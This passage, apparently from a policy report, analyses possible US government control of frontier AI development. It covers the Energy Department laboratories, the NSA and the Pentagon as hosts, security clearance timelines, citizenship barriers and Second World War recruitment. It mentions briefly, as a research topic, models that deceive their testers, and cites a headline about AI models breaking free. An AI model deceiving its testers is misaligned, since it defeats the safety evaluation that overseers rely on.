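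Soft nationalization is more likely over the next few years, since it needs no single dramatic decision and now has some support in both parties and among the companies. The Force's report, due around February, could give an early indication. A recommendation that company researchers hold clearances, or that officials approve large training runs, would be strong evidence of a move toward soft nationalization, as would a request to Congress for money to train an advanced model rather than buy one. More purchasing agreements would be weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon will want good AI whatever happens to the companies.

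### Who would decide whether a model is safe

Under the arrangements in place at the end of 2026, company staff decide whether a model is safe enough to train and release. Officials can test it, complain about it or refuse to buy it. Contracts for classified networks give officials more say over how models are used, such as whether analysts may rely on a model when choosing targets. A specialist with a security clearance could influence that decision but would have little say over what the company trains next.

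Supply-chain designations and orders under the Defense Production Act would give officials indirect influence over safety. A purchasing official might demand that a developer stop its model from refusing certain requests, and a specialist in the same agency could warn that the change would make the model less predictable. The developer's engineers would still make the change, and they would know best how it affected the model.

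Officials with security clearances would make some safety decisions if the government began to approve training runs, station liaisons in laboratories or appoint directors on security grounds. They would see the companies' secrets and intelligence about foreign rivals. But most of their evidence would come from the developers' researchers, who could influence a decision by choosing which tests to run. Congress could also give these powers to a civilian regulator, as it might under Amodei's proposals, and many of the regulator's staff could then work without a high-level clearance.

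In a directed consortium or a state-run program, nearly everyone who made safety decisions would have a clearance, and company staff would take part only if the project's leaders brought them in. Early placement would be most valuable in these two cases, which public evidence suggests are also the least likely. If control comes gradually, the government will need specialists to judge safety cases, and the companies will need specialists to make honest ones.

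## Whether the Energy Department's laboratories would host a project

A consortium or a state-run program would need a host, the agency or company that ran the site and decided whom to admit. An early post would help a specialist most if she already worked for that host. At any other agency, she might have the right clearance but lack the need to know.

Working for the right agency might not be enough either. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the White House imposed limits in June 2026, though the staff presumably kept their clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026).

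The Energy Department's national laboratories are an obvious candidate because they grew out of the Manhattan Project. Trump invoked that project when he launched the department's AI program, the Genesis Mission, in 2025. But Gibbons warns that nuclear comparisons can mislead. Having built the bomb is a poor reason to expect the laboratories to build AGI, and their current staff, computers and budgets are better evidence of whether they would host a project.

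### The laboratories and their contractors

The department says its 17 national laboratories have about 40,000 scientists. Most, such as Argonne near Chicago and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, do largely unclassified research. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design nuclear explosives. Sandia, also in New Mexico, engineers most of a weapon's other parts, including those that prevent an accidental explosion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department, oversees these three laboratories.

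The government owns nearly all the sites but pays contractors to run them. Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M and the research organization Battelle, runs Los Alamos, and a company set up by the University of Chicago runs Argonne. In *Genesis Mission*, The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of the program, traces this arrangement to 1942, when the government needed thousands of scientists faster than it could hire them itself.

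A specialist could work for a laboratory's contractor without becoming a civil servant. The contractor could hire her outside the federal pay scale and sponsor her for a Q clearance, and she might work directly on a model. A federal official at the NNSA would be further from the research but could approve budgets and make decisions that contractors legally can't. If the laboratories hosted an AGI project, the contractor's scientists would probably be the first to notice a dangerous result, and federal officials would have the authority to stop the work.

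### The case for the laboratories

Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, argued in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology* (2024) that the Energy Department should lead the government's work on AI. He wrote that "no other agency is as well placed to do this," noting that the department ran the most capable scientific computers, produced more scientific data than anyone else and was responsible for nuclear security. He also thought that officials would need expertise independent of the companies they regulated, which the laboratories could supply. Stevens was making a case for funding his own institution, but the department does have the assets he listed.

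Experience with secrecy is probably the most important of them. The weapons laboratories already have guarded sites, classified networks and many Q-cleared scientists, all of which an AI company would have to acquire. They are also adapting their networks to AI. In January 2026, the NNSA began a $10 million trial with Amazon Web Services to test AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. By July it had authorized its first agency-wide cloud for Secret and Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapons design, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

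The laboratories also have decades of experience with machines that must never fail in certain ways. Scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's weapons, and the laboratory directors report every year on whether the stockpile remains safe and reliable. A project could use these practices in its safety cases, but they would transfer imperfectly. Physicists understand a warhead's fixed design well, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict a model's behavior, which can change with each round of training.

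President Biden's October 2024 memorandum gave the department a direct role in AI safety. The NNSA was to lead the government's tests of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risks, and the department was to build large facilities that could use such models for research and intelligence analysis, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). In NSPM-11, which replaced that memorandum, President Trump told the Secretary of Energy to work through the Genesis Mission to develop ways of "applying AI to national security missions", with private partners if useful. That gives the laboratories a security role, but the clause concerns applications and doesn't require anyone to build a general model.

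The Energy Department's laboratories already run models that companies have trained. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that the researchers' work would include protecting the power grid and reducing the risk of nuclear war. OpenAI researchers with clearances would review the proposed uses and advise on safety. A consortium could extend this arrangement by having company researchers bring a model to a guarded site and work on it beside laboratory staff.

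### From the 2024 proposal to the Genesis Mission

The laboratories came closest to proposing their own advanced general models in 2024. That May, the department announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Secretary David Turk asked his audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). Stevens's plan had two groups of large models, one for open science and one for national security. The department would train them on its own supercomputers and then adapt them to particular tasks.

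Utility Dive reported that a bill in Congress would have given the program $2.4 billion a year for five years. By November 2024 the program still had no funding, according to notes by Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission a year later, on November 24, 2025. His order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the department to combine federal scientific data and computers in one secure platform, train models for particular sciences, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order requires strict vetting of users, which would help a secret project. It also puts the president's science adviser in overall charge, so the department would not have full control even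 of its own program.

Most of the money has gone to applied science. In July 2026 the department announced 278 Genesis Mission awards worth up to $5 billion in total. Its laboratories lead 87 of the projects and universities lead 168, according to Mark Skinner of the research policy group SSTI. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). Later awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The title of the announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026), uses the administration's new name for AI of every kind, so it does not indicate an attempt to build superintelligence.

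The weapons side of the program looks similar. In June the NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its engineers developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. They used AI to get from design to flight faster and more cheaply. A safety specialist on such a team would learn how the weapons complex works but would do little work on controlling general-purpose models.

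Sources disagree about how much of the funding is new. When Trump signed the order, White House officials said that Congress had already provided money in the July 2025 tax and spending law (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). Lockwood argues that two early packages, of $320 million and $293 million, were largely existing research money under a new label. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

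Both chambers of Congress turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft from November 2026 would cap Genesis-related work at about $468 million. "We are limited by funding," Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. By then, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged another $2.5 billion, much of it as computing time and access to their models.

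In its first year, the Genesis Mission gave the laboratories a shared platform and closer ties to the AI companies, but it also made them more dependent on those companies. An official who wanted to start an AGI project there would find an organization designed to use advanced models, with very little experience making them.

### What the laboratories lack

The laboratories' clearest shortfall is in computing power. All of the Energy Department's supercomputers together use only about 230 megawatts, according to *Genesis Mission*, a set of Idaho National Laboratory slides by Myshatyn (2026). Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists a single private site, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly four times as much. The department's supercomputers are also spread over several sites, and some are unsuited to training large models.

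New machines will narrow the gap but not close it, because private companies will keep building over the same years. Lockwood counts about 10,000 AI chips each in Lux, at Oak Ridge, and Equinox, at Argonne, and calls both machines modest. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that Solstice, a much bigger machine also for Argonne, would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. Los Alamos will get two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028, according to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026).

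Gil has complained repeatedly about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). The NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said his agency had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because it had to simulate nuclear explosions. With AI, he said, the government "can no longer set the pace". He also thinks agencies can't keep up if they take the traditional five to seven years to buy equipment. On that schedule, a machine ordered when Aschenbrenner expects a project to begin would arrive in the 2030s.

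A president in a hurry could get around the shortage of computing power. Congress might pay to rent a data center, or officials might reserve a cloud provider's chips under the Defense Production Act. The laboratories could then manage a project whose computers were elsewhere, though they would have more trouble replacing the people.

Few of the department's 40,000 scientists have trained one of the most advanced AI models. Stevens's own slides include a chart of industry overtaking universities in producing important AI systems, and the names of the 327 people who developed Meta's Llama 3 model. A laboratory that wanted such a team would have to recruit most of it from AI companies, which pay far more than the government. Federal pay limits don't apply to the contractors that run the laboratories, but the department covers their payroll, so officials would have to approve salaries far above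 what other laboratory scientists earn. Livermore is within commuting distance of some San Francisco companies, but most recruits to Los Alamos would have to move to a small town in the New Mexico mountains.

### Other possible hosts

The NSA has the strongest claim on security. Its staff know how foreign spies steal secrets, and its AI Security Center already works with the AI companies. In NSPM-11, Trump asked the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security uses, including high-security systems. These duties involve guarding and examining other people's models, which gives the NSA no obvious reason to manage thousands of researchers building a new one. The loss of Mythos 5 in June also shows how much the agency's work depends on a supplier and on the White House.

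The Department of War has far more money than the other agencies and the most experience with large contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close work between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. OpenAI also agreed to place its engineers alongside government staff on classified projects, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. The Pentagon could fund a consortium and set the consortium's goals without owning a laboratory. But Pentagon officials would judge the result as a military product, and the dispute with Anthropic suggests that they may punish a developer that insists on limits.

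The government could start soonest at existing company sites, which already have the chips and the researchers. NSPM-11 lays some of the groundwork. In it, Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to form partnerships with willing companies by early October 2026. Officials may help these companies vet their staff, test their defenses and protect their data centers. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House was already developing secret safety measures with AI firms in August, although some lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The main drawback, which Harris and Harris describe, is that many weaknesses in a commercial data center are expensive or slow to repair once the building is finished.

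| Possible host | Main strength | Main weakness | Likely work for a safety specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Cleared scientists and classified sites | Too little computing power and few people who have trained advanced models | Testing models for weapons risks and reviewing safety cases |
| NSA | Knowledge of spying and computer security | Little reason to run a large research program | Testing models and protecting them from theft |
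| Department of War | Money and experience with large contracts | Depends on companies for the technology | Setting contract terms and judging military uses |
| Company sites under government security | Researchers, chips and working models | Buildings and staff not chosen for secrecy | Alignment research, or oversight as a government liaison |

Company sites seem the most likely place to train a model if a project begins in the next few years, because any other host would first have to move the staff or find the computers. The laboratories are better placed to host particular parts, such as nuclear tests, classified uses and the verification work that Hastings-Woodhouse would send to Sandia. They would be more likely to host the main project if officials had several years to build, or cared more about secrecy than speed.

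Even before an announcement, official plans may settle whether the laboratories would host a project. Trump assigned his science adviser and budget director to plan NSPM-11's high-security computing facilities in coordination with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, but he didn't say who would own the facilities. If the plan gave them to the Energy Department and Congress funded them, the case for placing experts at a laboratory would be considerably stronger.

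### Posts that would stay useful under several hosts

Any of these hosts would need people who can tell whether a general-purpose model is dangerous. A specialist who tests models at the NSA, the NNSA or the civilian testing center could use the same skill at another host. Specialists who help write the government's standard test methods might influence a project even if it never hires them. The White House memorandum also requires the security agencies to prioritize research on making AI systems "steerable" and "controllable". Posts in that research would best match an alignment specialist's existing skills, provided the work concerned advanced models and not a single weapon or sensor.

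Posts that deal with several companies would also keep their value. An official who helps AI developers protect their models learns how those companies operate and gets to know their security and research staff. She would be useful in a consortium or at a company site, and an Energy Department laboratory that had to bring in outside models would need her too. A specialist who buys AI for one branch of the armed forces might learn just as much about contracts, but the people she knew would matter less if another department ran the project.

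Some openings at the laboratories are easier to get but less relevant. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). A young scientist could use this money to start a career at the laboratories, but if she spent it modeling fusion plasmas at an unclassified site, she would probably have no Q clearance and no contact with the people who would plan an AGI project.

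The post most likely to stay useful wherever the project is hosted may be one outside government. The OpenAI researchers who advise the weapons laboratories hold clearances and remain company employees, and the engineers whom OpenAI promised to the Pentagon would be in much the same position. If officials moved the company's model to Los Alamos or a military site, or put it behind new fences at the company's own data center, they would probably need some of these people to go with it. But such a researcher's position would depend on her employer's standing with the government. In February 2026 the Energy Department counted Anthropic among its Genesis partners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), and that same week Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

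## How long clearances take and who cannot get one

Wherever the government put an AGI project, its managers would have to vet most of the outsiders they hired. If the project launched suddenly, vetting ordinary applicants would probably take longer than the launch, as people who urge specialists to enter government early assume. But a president can give chosen people access on the day they start work, and some leading researchers can't get a clearance no matter how early they apply.

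### From job offer to access

Before an American alignment researcher at a university can test models for an intelligence agency, the agency must select her for a post and agree to sponsor her for a clearance. LawAI found in November 2025 that even the expedited routes into federal service routinely take three to six months. Hiring teams are often short of staff and may not know enough about AI to judge her quickly. They commonly use advanced degrees as a measure of skill, though some excellent AI researchers don't have one.

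She then fills in the security questionnaire and gives her fingerprints. Investigators send back about 3 percent of cases because of problems such as incomplete forms, and each rejection adds an average of 12.5 days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees federal vetting, and the four senior officials who lead it include OPM's director, Scott Kupor, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

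If a few quick checks raise no concerns, the agency can make a preliminary determination and let a candidate start work. Between April and June 2026, this took an average of 24 days for Top Secret posts and 11 days for Secret posts. About 80 percent of people in vetting don't have to wait for a final decision before they start, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That estimate is rough, because only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. People who start this way may not yet be allowed to read classified files, so a model tester might spend her first months on unclassified tasks.

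The full investigation continues in the meantime. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations, though several intelligence agencies investigate their own staff, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. LawAI attributes the long waits mainly to interviews with an applicant's family, friends, neighbors and colleagues.

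An adjudicator then weighs the results. Agencies are automating this step for simpler cases, which saves weeks, but a researcher with foreign co-authors and years of conference travel may not qualify. If the adjudicator approves her, she needs further review before she can see sensitive compartmented information (SCI).

Some agencies also require a polygraph, which records physical signs of stress during questioning. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a former CIA and NSA executive calls the CIA's process "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting". The process took the executive about six months, decades ago, and can take considerably longer today.

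### Official processing times

A Top Secret clearance takes roughly five to eight months and a Secret clearance roughly three to six and a half months, according to official averages. The averages vary because officials count different groups of people and sometimes leave out the slowest cases.

| Applicants and cases averaged | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90 percent | January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
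| Whole government, fastest 90 percent | April to June 2026 (projected) | 82 days | 146 days |
| Defense contractors, fastest 90 percent | October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Defense contractors, all cases | Mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

The council published the government-wide figures. The contractor figures come from DCSA, as reported in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) and a later ClearanceJobs article. DCSA changed its method between the two, so nobody can tell from them whether contractors' waits have grown.

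In 2004 Congress set the practice of reporting times for only the fastest 90 percent of cases, and the council began replacing it in 2026. For the investigation stage of a Top Secret clearance, the average between April and June was 67 days without the slowest tenth of cases and 82 days with them. Someone with relatives in China or a complicated financial history is more likely than most to be in that tenth.

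ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that the government-wide average also includes a very large number of military recruits. The contractor figures are therefore more relevant to an AI researcher joining a defense company. In the newest contractor figures, the 243 days for a Top Secret clearance consist of 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, so more investigators would shorten less than half of the wait.

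The Energy Department's L clearance requires the same level of investigation as a Secret clearance, and its Q clearance the same as Top Secret. So the figures above are a reasonable first guess for someone joining a nuclear weapons laboratory, though the department may adjudicate cases faster or slower than DCSA.

Older official figures on clearance times are unreliable. GAO checked timeliness data from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 86 percent of it was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 percent or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that officials have since revised. Much of the data agencies gave Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long the process took.

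The government-wide average wait for a Top Secret clearance fell from 205 days in the last quarter of 2025 to 148 in the following quarter, still above the target of 75. But the number of pending investigations has started to rise again, and the council warns that this could slow new cases.

Automation might bring larger gains. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a DCSA official who said the agency was using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them to a human. If the agency could automate whole cases this way, most of the argument for getting cleared years ahead would disappear. But the agency has reason to speak well of its own reforms, and the official averages are still measured in months.

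### The wait after a project is announced

LawAI estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and a Top Secret clearance with SCI takes six months to over a year. Adding its estimate for hiring gives a rough timeline for a newcomer who applies on the day the government announces an AGI project. The shorter waits in the table are based on the illustrative assumptions that the agency can start the clearance one month into hiring and that an interim clearance saves three months.

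| How officials handle the application | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring first, then clearance | 3–6 months plus 6–12 months | 9–18 months |
| Hiring and clearance together | 1 month plus 6–12 months | 7–13 months |
| Together, with an interim clearance | The same, less 3 months | 4–10 months |
| Applicant already has the clearance | 3–6 months for hiring | 3–6 months |

Cases that run past a year would take longer than any of these. But a specialist who already worked for the host might only need her managers to reassign her.

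An existing clearance saves someone at another agency or a company less time than the headline figures, because the project's managers must still hire her. By these estimates, she would start four to seven months before a newcomer whose hiring and clearance overlapped, and one to four months before a newcomer with an interim clearance. A few months could still be decisive if the founders wrote the project's rules in its first half year. If the project took about two years to organize, as the atomic bomb program did, even the slowest newcomer could arrive in time.

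AI development moves faster than the clearance process. Contractors now spend 243 days getting a Top Secret clearance. Even under the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed, companies could start building on a new model after 60 to 90 days, so two such waits would fit within the clearance period. A researcher who applied because of one model's behavior might start work after its developer had replaced it twice.

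Policy also changes quickly. Someone who began a 243-day clearance process on June 5, 2026, the day Trump signed his memorandum on AI in national security, would finish in early February 2027. The Super Intelligence Force, which didn't exist when that person applied, is due to report just before then.

Officials could avoid much of this delay by vetting people before they need them, as they would for a reserve. Cost is a minor obstacle. LawAI puts the typical price of a first Top Secret clearance at a little over $5,000, though cases that need extra investigation or priority treatment cost more.

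### Citizenship and other barriers

The citizenship requirement probably excludes more AI researchers than any other clearance rule. Only American citizens can get a clearance, and LawAI notes that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States. Those who have become citizens can apply, but a project that took only cleared staff could still lose some of the people who best understood its models.

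Officials can sometimes make an exception called a Limited Access Authorization, which lets a foreign citizen with a rare skill see particular classified information for a particular job. It isn't a clearance, and it doesn't cover Top Secret material, intelligence or nuclear weapons data. A foreign alignment researcher might be able to use one to help with a narrow technical problem, but she couldn't read intelligence on China's progress or attend the meetings where leaders discussed it.

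The government can also bar foreign researchers from work that requires no clearance. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models that applied to foreign persons even inside the United States, so the company cut off its own foreign employees along with its customers. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article adds that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

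Rules of this kind are especially likely to affect safety testers. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may produce information that export law controls, and whoever runs the test will see it. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends a published framework for vetting foreign staff according to the risk of the access each person has. Trump's June memorandum partly supports this by letting the security agencies help willing companies vet their personnel. A company could then keep more of its foreign researchers, though a government-run site might still refuse to admit them.

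An American citizen can still be denied a clearance if adjudicators think a foreign government could put pressure on her through relatives, friends or money. A foreign research grant doesn't automatically disqualify her, but she should expect questions about who funded it and what they received in return. She can save time by keeping a record of her foreign travel, collaborators and funders before she applies.

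Past drug use causes particular trouble for people from the technology industry. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost none, while others may overlook drug use that ended several years earlier. Most states have legalized marijuana for at least some purposes, but using it can still count against federal applicants. Agencies can waive the usual standard for someone they badly need, but they seem to do so case by case, without consistent rules. A researcher whom one agency turns down might therefore get a clearance at another. LawAI wants officials to consider fewer years of an applicant's past drug use and to coordinate their standards.

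Limits on publication don't disqualify anyone from a clearance, but they may discourage researchers from seeking one. People who receive SCI access sign an agreement to submit certain writing for official review before they publish it, and the duty continues after they leave. An academic could still publish unrelated work, but if she studied how models deceive their testers at both the agency and her university, she might have trouble showing that her university papers didn't draw on classified knowledge.

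Britain has a different system, with three main clearance levels above basic employment checks. Vetting officials normally expect applicants to have lived in the United Kingdom for about three years for the Counter-Terrorist Check, five for the Security Check, which allows regular access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which allows regular access to Top Secret material. They need records to examine, though they can make exceptions. Foreign citizens can hold some of these clearances, but departments reserve certain posts for British citizens. A researcher who recently moved to Britain might therefore be eligible for government work on AI but not for its most secret parts.

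### Keeping a clearance

A specialist who gets cleared early will eventually lose that advantage unless she keeps a job that requires access. LawAI reports that contractors need a new clearance after more than 24 months without access, although officials may grant it faster than the original. The government's new vetting rules appear more generous to people who return, since GAO says officials repeat the initial vetting for people who have been away for more than five years. How soon a former official could return may depend on whether her new agency has adopted these rules.

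Moving between agencies can also cause delays. Experts told LawAI that staff with active clearances sometimes wait weeks or months for a new agency to accept their clearances, even when the new post doesn't require a higher level of access. Agencies interpret the standards differently, and contractors may have more trouble than federal employees.

DCSA's average time to accept an existing clearance fell from 40 days in mid-2019 to one day by mid-2022, according to the Performance Accountability Council. But the current figures cover only DCSA's decisions for people moving within the Department of War, so they don't show how long an NSA employee would wait for the Energy Department to accept their clearance. GAO found in 2024 that the government lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept one another's clearances.

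Automated checks can create obstacles for people who already hold clearances. The government used to reinvestigate people every several years but now monitors their records continuously. Officials have to resolve any possible problem a check turns up, and the number of these cases awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Contractors complained to DCSA that an open case can halt an employee's move to a new program and that nobody can tell them when the case will close. An open case could therefore keep a specialist who had held a clearance for five years from joining a project in the month it began.

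### Clearing people in weeks

A president can bypass the normal wait. On January 20, 2025, Trump told the White House Counsel to list staff who would immediately receive interim Top Secret clearances with SCI access for up to six months. The directive also gives them immediate access to the buildings and technology they need, and lets the Counsel add names to the list or revoke a clearance (Federal Register, 2025). Trump cited a backlog of people hired by the Executive Office of the President who couldn't yet do their jobs. Orpett (2025) noted in Lawfare that Trump gave the listed staff the highest level of clearance without full investigations.

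The memorandum shows that people without existing clearances could be included when a project began. A president who could clear his political staff this way could probably do the same for a dozen AI researchers. Clayton and Kupor, two of the officials who oversee federal vetting, also help lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a president who wanted faster vetting for an AI project would already have the right people in place.

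Temporary access can also last longer than intended. Natalie Harp, a White House aide, worked there for more than a year without completing the normal clearance process and several times declined to begin it, according to an MS Now report summarized by Homeland Security News Wire. She may have been among those who received interim access in January 2025, and she has since received a clearance. Her case is unusual, but it suggests that how strictly the rules are applied depends partly on how much a president wants someone nearby.

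Agency heads have less freedom, but they can still speed up a clearance. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered security officers to clear Robert Oppenheimer in 1943 despite their doubts. Today agencies can grant interim clearances after an initial review of the paperwork, which LawAI's experts say can save several months. Some agencies rarely use them, and some restrict holders so tightly that they can do little useful work.

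Agencies can also allow one-time access, in which a senior official lets someone briefly see material above their normal level for a specific purpose. The Pentagon's version requires the person to already have a clearance. One-time access of this kind could let an official with a Secret clearance attend one urgent briefing about a dangerous model, but it wouldn't let a university researcher join the project.

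Shortcuts in the clearance process carry risks that a project's leaders might take seriously. In February 2025 Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, demanded the names of staff who had received interim clearances and wrote that skipping background checks "poses a major risk to our national security" (Nextgov's *Senior Democrat wants to know who in the Trump White House got* (2025)). The danger would be greater in an AGI project, where a single spy might steal an algorithm that took years to discover. If leaders had justified the project by citing the threat from China, they would find it awkward to let in hundreds of researchers without investigating them.

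The government could reasonably make exceptions for a few people and send everyone else through the normal clearance process. A famous alignment researcher might get access within days because the president's advisers asked for her by name. A capable but unknown engineer could wait a year, so he would benefit more from getting a clearance early.

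## How wartime programs recruited scientists after they began

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain had to rush to recruit thousands of scientists for secret programs, mostly after the programs had begun. A much smaller group designed the programs, and nearly all of its members already knew senior officials.

### The founders of the National Defense Research Committee

When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, the engineer Vannevar Bush feared that the United States would have to fight without modern weapons, according to OSTI's *National Defense Research Committee*, an Energy Department history. He was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which financed scientific research, and he chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body that ran its own laboratories and worked with both armed services. Over the next few months he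 planned a similar committee for other weapons and discussed it with James Conant, president of Harvard; Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Frank Jewett, who led both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences. Jewett already knew Bush well from the Academy's committees, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

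Bush took his proposal to President Roosevelt in June 1940, while Germany was invading France, and won approval in less than ten minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. He then recruited the committee's other civilian members by telephone. According to Baxter's *Scientists Against Time* (1968), the official history of the effort, Conant asked only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would lead it.

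The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) began with eight members and no other staff. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that at their first meeting, on July 2, the members set up five divisions, began recruiting from their own networks and decided to pay universities and companies to do the research. Paying outside institutions was radical for its time, and it let most of the scientists remain civilians with their usual employers. A scientist who learned of the committee on the day Bush met Roosevelt and won his approval would have had less than three weeks to influence the decision to use outside institutions.

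The committee recruited its researchers almost as quickly. Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and equipment, and by early August the committee had a guide to the best of them. By the end of that month, its chemists had approved contracts with 19 institutions, which started work without waiting for the paperwork. Time reported that at one stage about 100 more physicists were joining defense research every month. By October 1941, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists had taken part. By then, Roosevelt had placed the committee inside a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led. OSRD had about 1,500 personnel at its peak.

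### The Radiation Laboratory

The committee's largest enterprise was the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, which developed radar under a deliberately misleading name. According to the American Institute of Physics, a small panel called the Microwave Committee chose the laboratory's first three projects in 1940, before it had any staff. Its director, Lee DuBridge, was a physics professor from the University of Rochester. He later described the laboratory as a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (DuBridge, 1946).

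| Date | Staff |
|---|---|
| November 1940 | About 20 scientists |
| End of 1942 | More than 1,000 people |
| Late 1945 | Almost 3,900 people |

The first figure comes from Gross and Sampat and the last from the American Institute of Physics. The 1942 figure is less reliable because it comes from Safekipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, a simplified encyclopedia article. Even so, the scientists present at the start made up only about one in 200 of the eventual staff.

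Scientists usually joined because someone they knew was already there. Louis Moose's Berkeley professor recruited him in May 1941, only a year after he finished his first degree, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*. Gerald Tape, then a physicist at Cornell, recalls in ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* that a senior colleague, Robert Bacher, left for a laboratory at MIT and came back at Christmas 1941 to advise him to follow. Tape joined two months later, knowing only that the laboratory was at MIT.

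Vetting doesn't seem to have delayed the first recruits for long. At a lunch in Boston in October 1940, about two dozen of them signed secrecy agreements and then heard what the laboratory was for. Moose and Tape got in quickly although neither was famous. An unknown engineer could do so if someone the managers trusted vouched for him.

### The atomic bomb program

The scientists who first urged the government to study an atomic bomb did not get to run the program. The Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard prompted Einstein's 1939 appeal to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt gave the work to a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. According to Atomic Archive, when Vannevar Bush's National Defense Research Committee took over the Briggs committee in 1940, Bush removed its military members, barred foreign-born scientists from membership and stopped further publication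 of uranium research. The ban kept Szilard off the committee, though he could still work on uranium.

Bush also took the main decision to President Roosevelt. In October 1941 he explained the state of the research, and Roosevelt told him to proceed. General Groves was already in charge when the Army took over the research contracts on May 1, 1943. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) described the work as under Groves's immediate supervision and the "general direction" of a committee that Bush chaired. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves was the only person who knew the entire project, and he controlled its pace and priorities.

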